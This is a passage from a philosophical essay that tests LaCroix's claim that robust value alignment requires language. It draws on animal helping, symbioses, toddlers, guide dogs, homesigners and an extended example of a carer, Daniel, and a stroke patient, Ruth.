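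If alignment requires only fitting behavior, it is widespread enough that cleaner fish show it. Many social norms in Westra's sense produce this kind of alignment, though the crickets' march does not.

If alignment requires a motive that tracks the other's good, Rowlands's account shows how an animal or toddler could have it without language. The best candidates are two-year-olds, whose pupil responses suggested that they cared whether an adult got help, and male chimpanzees that looked after unrelated orphans for months. Rats are doubtful candidates, and cleaner fish don't qualify. Conduct that fits the other's good without this motive may end when circumstances change, such as when a penalty is removed. A helper with the motive can continue because it still has a reason to help. But it can respond only to needs it can notice, so a chimpanzee can respond to an orphan's whimper but not to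 a need that nobody has shown it.

If alignment requires endorsement, Korsgaard's standard excludes all the animals and probably the toddlers too. This would not prove the necessity claim, because they would fail for lack of reflection, and LaCroix would still need to show that reflection requires language. He would also need to explain why alignment requires endorsement, since the grocer in his example can serve someone well just to keep her as a customer.

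If Davidson is right that creatures without language have no beliefs, they also have no aims or values in the ordinary sense, so there is nothing to align. Language would then be necessary for value alignment because it is necessary for having values, rather than because simple signals carry too little information. LaCroix can't easily use this argument, since he accepts that simple communication can align simple values.

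Endorsement does have one practical advantage, because it lets people correct their own motives. Someone who realises she helps only people who resemble her can decide to help others too, whereas a rat has to live with another strain before it will help rats of that strain. But reflection can also make alignment worse. Huckleberry Finn endorsed the values of a society that kept slaves, and if he had acted on them, he would have handed Jim over.

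## What the cases show about the need for language

Whatever it takes to act on a value, one can compare the cases by what the helpers do and what makes them do it.

| Case | Whose values | Likely motive | Signals | New situations and self-interest | Others' language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats and mice | One companion's wish to get out | Company, caught distress | Struggling, calls, scent | Help some strangers; help less if they can leave | Almost none |
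| Chimpanzees | One individual's goal, or an orphan's needs for months | Unclear in tests; plausibly concern in the longest adoptions | Reaching, begging, whimpers | Mixed in tests; large sacrifices in some adoptions | Some at the sanctuary, none at Taï |
| Animal parents | The young in their nest or care | Attachment, at least in mammals | Cries, begging | Great sacrifices, but rarely for others' young | None |
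| Cleaner fish | A client's interest in losing parasites | Food, avoiding a chase | Jolts, chases, departures | Cheat when nothing stops them | None |
| Guide dogs | A handler's route and safety | Food, praise, company, perhaps concern | Short commands, the harness | Cope with new streets; easily distracted | A great deal |
| Honeyguides | Hunters' wish for honey | Wax | Calls, flight | May stop halfway or lead elsewhere | Very little |
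| Toddlers | An adult's immediate goal | Concern, or wanting to join in | Reaching, gaze, some words | Some give up food; many grab toys | Probably some |
| Homesigners and people with aphasia | Lasting concerns of family and friends | Probably the same as other people's | Gestures, a few words | Cope with new problems; self-interest untested | A great deal |

Most of these helpers serve one individual at a time, and usually a single need. The widest claim for any animal is that African elephants practise the values of ubuntu, an African philosophy that centres morality on community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this argument, made by Wrage and colleagues (2024). Elephants care for infants together, help vulnerable members and rely on their elders' knowledge. If the argument is right, they are aligned with a way of life and not just with one companion's wish. But the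 argument is based on how elephants already live, which doesn't show what they would do about a need their community had never faced.

In most of these cases, the needs are also immediate and easy to perceive. A rat can smell that its cagemate is upset, and a toddler can see which marker the man wants. This was true even in the long adoptions. Gia needed carrying for months, but Porthos could see that need each day. Only the homesigners and the people with aphasia clearly deal with concerns that nobody can point at, such as a debt or a plan for next month, and they live among people who talk.

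In most cases, too, much of the alignment was in place before the particular problem came up. Some of it is inherited. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) describes bullhorn acacias, trees that feed and house ants, which defend them against plant-eating animals. The trees' nectar contains almost no sucrose, so most ants ignore it, and the resident ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose. They now depend on the tree, so they have good reason to defend it. Alignment can also come from upbringing, as in rats that help the strain they grew up with, or from training, as in guide dogs. The threat of sanctions keeps cleaner fish from biting. Plants can impose sanctions too. In many partnerships where an insect pollinates a flower and lays its eggs there, the plant aborts fruit that contains too many eggs.

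These sources of alignment differ most in how fast they can change. Reed warblers inherit a rule for feeding chicks, and a pair with a cuckoo in its nest can't revise the rule in time. A rat needs about two weeks with a companion of another strain before it will help other rats of that strain. A female cleaner fish behaves better within minutes of being chased. Language can work faster than any of these, and it can change behavior before the first mistake, while a chase comes only after one.

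### The premises against the cases

LaCroix's seven-step argument begins with delegation. Hardly any of the cases fit LaCroix's structural definition, even if we widen it to cover any kind of principal and agent. The trapped rat, for example, did not delegate the task of opening the door to its cagemate. Only the guide dogs clearly act on behalf of someone who has asked them to.

He could say that the other cases are therefore irrelevant. Rats and toddlers would then not count against his claim that language is necessary, but the claim would cover only agents that take on tasks for others. Alternatively, he could keep his most general wording, on which the problem is how any two agents align their values. The claim would then apply to natural agents in general and the cases would be possible counterexamples, but his argument from principal-agent theory would no longer cover the whole claim.

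Biologists also use a looser concept of delegation. Hammerstein and Noë report that biologists, like economists, study principal-agent problems in which a principal offers a job without being sure that the agent will do it properly. In this sense, a client fish that holds still for a cleaner has offered it a job. More of the cases count as delegation under this concept, including those in which nobody has instructed the agent but it does the work well enough because the principal can leave or punish it.

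The cases only partly support the third step, that alignment problems are mainly problems of information. Ignorance explains why reed warblers feed cuckoos and why an 18-month-old doesn't think of fetching a blanket for someone who is cold. Conflicting interests explain just as many of the failures: the panda that abandons one of her twins, the cleaner fish that prefers mucus, the toddler who keeps a screaming child's toy, and Ulysse, who gave up his orphans when his rivals made trouble. More information would not have prevented any of these failures. A defender of the third step can answer that contracts would have, but apes have no courts to enforce them.

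According to the fourth step, solving a problem of information asymmetry requires some capacity to transfer information. Scheuring and Yu (2012), in *How to assemble a beneficial microbiome in three easy steps*, describe a solution in which the two parties exchange no information. Attine ants grow a fungus for food and carry bacteria on their bodies, some of which make antibiotics that protect the fungus. The soil is full of bacteria, and an ant doesn't need to inspect them. In the model, useful and useless bacteria compete for food that the ant supplies. The useless ones have the advantage at first, since in the illustrative figures they can grow at a rate of 2.5, compared with 2 for the useful ones, which also divert a fifth of their food to making antibiotics.

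If the ant supplies little food, the useless bacteria outcompete the useful ones. If it supplies plenty, the useful ones can make enough antibiotic to suppress their rivals. They then take over if there are enough of them at the start, for example because the ant inherited some from its colony. Economists call this screening. The host sets conditions that suit good partners and drive off bad ones, so the ant "never needs to know" how good any individual bacterium is.

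Screening can fail because some bacteria resist the antibiotics without making any, so they share the benefit without the effort. Scheuring and Yu rely on other mechanisms to explain why such cheats don't take over. Bacteria spread slowly over a surface and mostly have their own kind as neighbours, so a cheat often ends up among other cheats. The first dose of antibiotic also protects the fungus more than later doses do, which lets producers and cheats coexist. Screening therefore deals much better with what LaCroix calls hidden knowledge, here the kind of bacterium, than with hidden action. To deal with hidden action, a host may have to observe its partners. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses glowing bacteria that hide its outline from predators below. According to Hammerstein and Noë, the squid senses the light and somehow gets rid of bacteria that stay dark.

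Bacteria have no values in the ordinary sense, so neither partnership is a case of value alignment. Both partnerships are relevant because each has the structure of a principal-agent problem and the partners don't use words. LaCroix might reply that natural selection did carry information, since ants that fed the wrong amount left fewer descendants. This is fair, but evolution is not communication between the ant and the bacterium. If the fourth step is about information passing between the two parties, the ant model counts against it. If the step also includes evolution, perception and trial and error, the ant model doesn't count against it, but LaCroix then has to compare language with all of these in the sixth step, not just with cries and gestures.

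Inherited or early-learned expectations also bear on LaCroix's objection that behaviour is too ambiguous to reveal a goal, because they can let an observer guess the goal well even when the behaviour is as ambiguous as LaCroix says. Suppose that a man's outstretched arm fits 20 possible goals equally well, such as getting the marker he dropped, stretching his back or touching the floor. An observer with no expectations gives each goal a probability of 5%. If a toddler already thinks it 90% likely that a person in this position wants the thing he dropped, the toddler will still think it 90% likely after watching, because the arm fits every goal equally well.

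An accurate guess depends on an accurate expectation, and inherited expectations, like a system's early training, go out of date when values change. Hunger, cold and fear change very little between generations, so a parent's expectations about them stay accurate, but a mother's wish about who should have her piano can change in a week. LaCroix also points out that a superintelligence would presumably have very little common ground with people, so such expectations would help it little. The helping experiments don't show how much of a toddler's expectation is inherited, since an 18-month-old has already had time to learn what people usually want.

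The comparison weakens the sixth step least, because none of the animals or toddlers conveyed anything like "if she rings before noon, tell her I've gone". The claim that language is necessary depends on whether robust alignment always needs such messages.

### Do the cases refute the claim?

A good counterexample needs high stakes, because LaCroix defines robustness relative to the stakes. Porthos and Gia are a strong candidate because Gia's survival depended on Porthos, he carried her for months near hostile neighbours, and neither had a language. A mother ape raising her own infant is a stronger one, because this care is normal for the species and lasts for years. If "robust" means close enough to perfect for the stakes, and the infant survives, it is hard to see what their alignment lacked.

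LaCroix would presumably reply that an infant's values are simple, and that he has already granted that simple communication can align simple values. This is true in most such cases. But the reply no longer defines robust alignment by what is at stake. Few things are more serious than an infant's survival, so if these pairs are not robustly aligned, the reason must be that the infant wants too few kinds of things.

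A guide dog and its handler could be reliable enough together even if the dog alone was not. Guide dogs are therefore a less clear counterexample than they seem, although they add delegation, private information on both sides and danger. Suppose a guide dog works for nearly nine years and crosses ten roads a day with its handler. That makes about 32,000 crossings, so a dog that got 99.9% of them right would still make about 32 mistakes, any of which might kill the handler. If she listened to the traffic and caught 99 in every 100 of the dog's mistakes, an average of about 0.3 mistakes would go uncaught over the dog's career. This assumes that she doesn't tend to miss the same cars as the dog, and a quiet car could fool them both. No study described here measured how often a working guide dog makes such mistakes.

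The cases count against the claim if LaCroix's definition is taken literally. A defender of the claim has to add something to the definition, most naturally a condition about complexity.

### Or are none of them robust?

In each case, the alignment fails under some conditions. Rats help less when they can leave, and warblers feed the wrong chick. Theory predicts some of these failures. Hammerstein and Noë argue that exchanges between organisms have to be self-stabilising because no police or judges enforce them, and that this makes their scope very small compared with human trade.

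For example, two animals could each guard the other's nest. The guard would lose 1 unit and the nest's owner would gain 3, so if both guarded, each would gain 2 overall. But an animal whose nest is guarded does better to leave and feed, since it then gains 3. If the two meet only once and nothing penalises leaving, neither guards and both gain nothing. People can avoid this outcome with an enforceable contract. Animals that meet repeatedly could in principle avoid it by returning favours, but Hammerstein and Noë think convincing examples of this are scarce and that choosing and leaving partners explains more of their cooperation.

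This is a serious case for the necessity claim, but two things weaken it. First, the nest owners' problem is a lack of enforcement, and a contract that nobody enforces would not solve it. Second, people who have language also fail under temptation, as when they neglect their parents or cheat their customers. If one such failure is enough to show that alignment is not robust, then perhaps no two people are robustly aligned, and the necessity claim is true only because there are no cases of robust alignment to which it could apply.

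A defender can avoid this by setting the standard between what animals manage and what people manage, but that standard needs some justification beyond separating the two groups. If "robust" means alignment that only language can achieve, then robust alignment requires language by definition, and no experiment on rats or infants could test the claim.

LaCroix's 2024 paper uses the same word, "robust", for alignment and for the linguistic communication he thinks it requires. The claim isn't circular, but the shared word makes it easy for readers to judge one by the other. "Language" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. A defender of the claim could call homesign a language if homesigners turn out to be well aligned with their families, and deny that it is one if they turn out to be badly aligned, so either result would seem to confirm the claim.

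In the signalling game, the best success rate depends only on the numbers of signals and states, whatever "language" means. LaCroix could therefore reasonably define robust alignment as success above some rate over some number of different states. If every pair that reached this level used language, that would be a discovery rather than a matter of definition. But he would have to specify the rate and the number of states, which he has deliberately not done.

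### A different kind of alignment

The remaining possibility is that the cases show genuine alignment of a different kind. On this view, a mother ape and her infant are aligned because of shared genes, attachment and a long evolutionary history. A homeowner and a plumber are aligned because she tells him what she wants, he tells her what it will cost, and either can change the terms later. Their alignment depends on values that people can state and revise, while the apes' depends on existing interests, emotions or habits. This would explain why animals can be both devoted and inflexible, and why strangers who don't care about each other can cooperate.

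Human alignment relies on more than language. A good nurse follows written instructions, but she also winces when a patient does, and she has habits from years of training that she could not put into words. Without these, the instructions would not be enough. Animals can also revise what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes claims that animals at play follow rules such as not being too rough, and that stronger animals hold back against weaker partners. If so, the stronger animal adjusts its behavior to suit its partner without any discussion.

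It is also suspicious to introduce a second kind of alignment just when counterexamples to the first turn up. The distinction is more convincing if it is about what the two parties can align on. An animal can adjust to how its partner reacts now, but it can't be asked to treat next Tuesday as an exception. That difference requires only a limit on what creatures without language can settle between them, not two kinds of alignment.

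### Measuring robustness without mentioning language

To test for that limit, researchers would need measures of alignment that a silent pair could in principle pass. Four seem reasonable.

One measure of helping is how many kinds of problem the helper can solve, including kinds it has never met. Toddlers who lifted the flap on the box did fairly well on this measure, while 14-month-olds who only handed things over did badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions wild chimpanzees that remove snares and help groupmates cross roads, both dangers that people created. These are observations, not tests, but they suggest that chimpanzees can help with more than sticks and pegs.

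Researchers can measure resistance to self-interest by increasing what a helper must give up until the helping stops. The toddlers who gave away fruit before a meal made a small sacrifice, and the adopting males at Taï made a much larger one.

The cases can also be compared by how many further attempts a helper needs after an error, and by whether the correction lasts once nobody is watching. A parent with a crying baby corrects mistakes quickly. A female cleaner fish also does, but only while the male can reach her.

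Higher stakes should require higher scores on the other three. An error rate of one in ten is acceptable in a helper that chooses somebody's biscuits, but not in a guide dog.

None of these measures involves words, and none should, since a test such as "follows a spoken request" would assume what it is supposed to find out. The pass mark could be the scores of ordinary pairs of people who share a language. If language is necessary, no pair without a language should match those scores on every measure. Porthos might score well on self-interest and stakes, but nobody knows how quickly he corrected his mistakes. Homesigners and their relatives are the most likely to prove the prediction wrong, but researchers would have to decide before the test whether homesign counts as a language.

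### A helper and a frail woman

The limit is easier to see if we make the needs harder and keep everything else the same. Suppose that Ruth, who is 88 and unsteady on her feet, has lost almost all her language in a stroke. Daniel, who looks after her, is intelligent and fond of her, so any failure will not be due to dullness or indifference. They can communicate only by pointing, nodding, shaking their heads and pulling faces.

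Ruth falls in the kitchen, and Daniel sees it and goes to her. He doesn't know whether to lift her or leave her still. When he touches her hip she cries out, so he stops and fetches a cushion. Ruth doesn't have to say anything to get his help, and her cry is enough to correct his first attempt. A dog could not do all of this, but it could notice the fall and perhaps bark until somebody came.

That evening Ruth wants her blue coat brushed and ready for tomorrow. She points at the coat and Daniel brings it, but she shakes her head. He tries the grey coat, then a blanket, and she rejects those too. Trial and error works with a crying baby because the right remedy is among the things the parent can try immediately. Here the right act is to have the coat ready tomorrow morning, so nothing Daniel offers tonight will satisfy her.

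Simple signals are harder to use at this step, but they can still work. If Ruth's sister visits every Wednesday, Daniel can infer from the day what the coat is for. Ruth and Daniel could also agree on a sign for "tomorrow", such as resting the head on folded hands, and Ruth could make it and then point at the coat. That combines two signals, but only in the trivial way that LaCroix doesn't count as language. Animals can also signal about things that are out of sight. A honeybee's waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of flowers that the other bees can't see.

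Ruth wants Daniel to wake her if the phone rings at night, but to wake her for her brother only if he is ill. Whether Daniel should wake her depends on three yes-or-no conditions: whether it is night, whether the caller is her brother and whether her brother is ill. These conditions give 2³, or eight, situations. A rule assigns "wake her" or "don't" to each situation, so Ruth's rule is one of 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A fourth condition would raise the number to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a list of fixed signals could not keep up for long as conditions were added.

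Combining signals no longer helps either. Ruth can point at the phone, the bed and her brother's photograph, but this could mean that Daniel should wake her when her brother calls, let her sleep when he calls, or phone him when she wakes up. Like simple signals in general, pointing can show which things are involved but not how one depends on another. A sentence can express that dependence with words such as "unless" and "only if".

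They could get round this by acting the rule out. Ruth could lie down, have Daniel make the phone ring, hold up the photograph and shake her head when he comes to wake her, then repeat the scene with a mime of illness and nod. Guide dog trainers do something similar when they stage an obstacle. With three conditions she needs up to eight scenes, which would be slow but possible. With six she would need up to 64, unless Daniel correctly guessed what she wanted in the scenes she left out, which he will do only where her wishes are the usual ones. She could instead correct him after each real call, but if her brother falls seriously ill only once, a correction after that call would come too late.

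The last difficulty is that Ruth's daughter has wishes that conflict with Ruth's. Ruth wants to bathe alone, but her daughter, who doesn't share a language with Daniel, wants him never to leave her mother alone in the bath. Simple signals reveal this conflict quite well, because Ruth pushes Daniel out of the bathroom and her daughter pushes him back in. By trial and error, he might even find that both calm down when he stands outside with the door ajar.

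Daniel can't learn this way why each of them objects. Perhaps Ruth hates being seen undressed and her daughter is afraid of another fall. These reasons are compatible even though the demands conflict, so anyone who knew both could suggest a woman helper, a handrail or an alarm. Ruth might also accept company on days when she feels dizzy, if her daughter agreed to drop the matter on other days. That bargain is conditional, and each of them has to know that the other has accepted it. It therefore raises the same problem as the rule about the phone, but now three people have to understand it in the same way. Language makes the bargain possible but doesn't ensure that anyone keeps it. If the daughter really wants her mother out of the house so that she can sell it, Daniel would still have to decide whose wishes to serve, however long they all discussed the bath.
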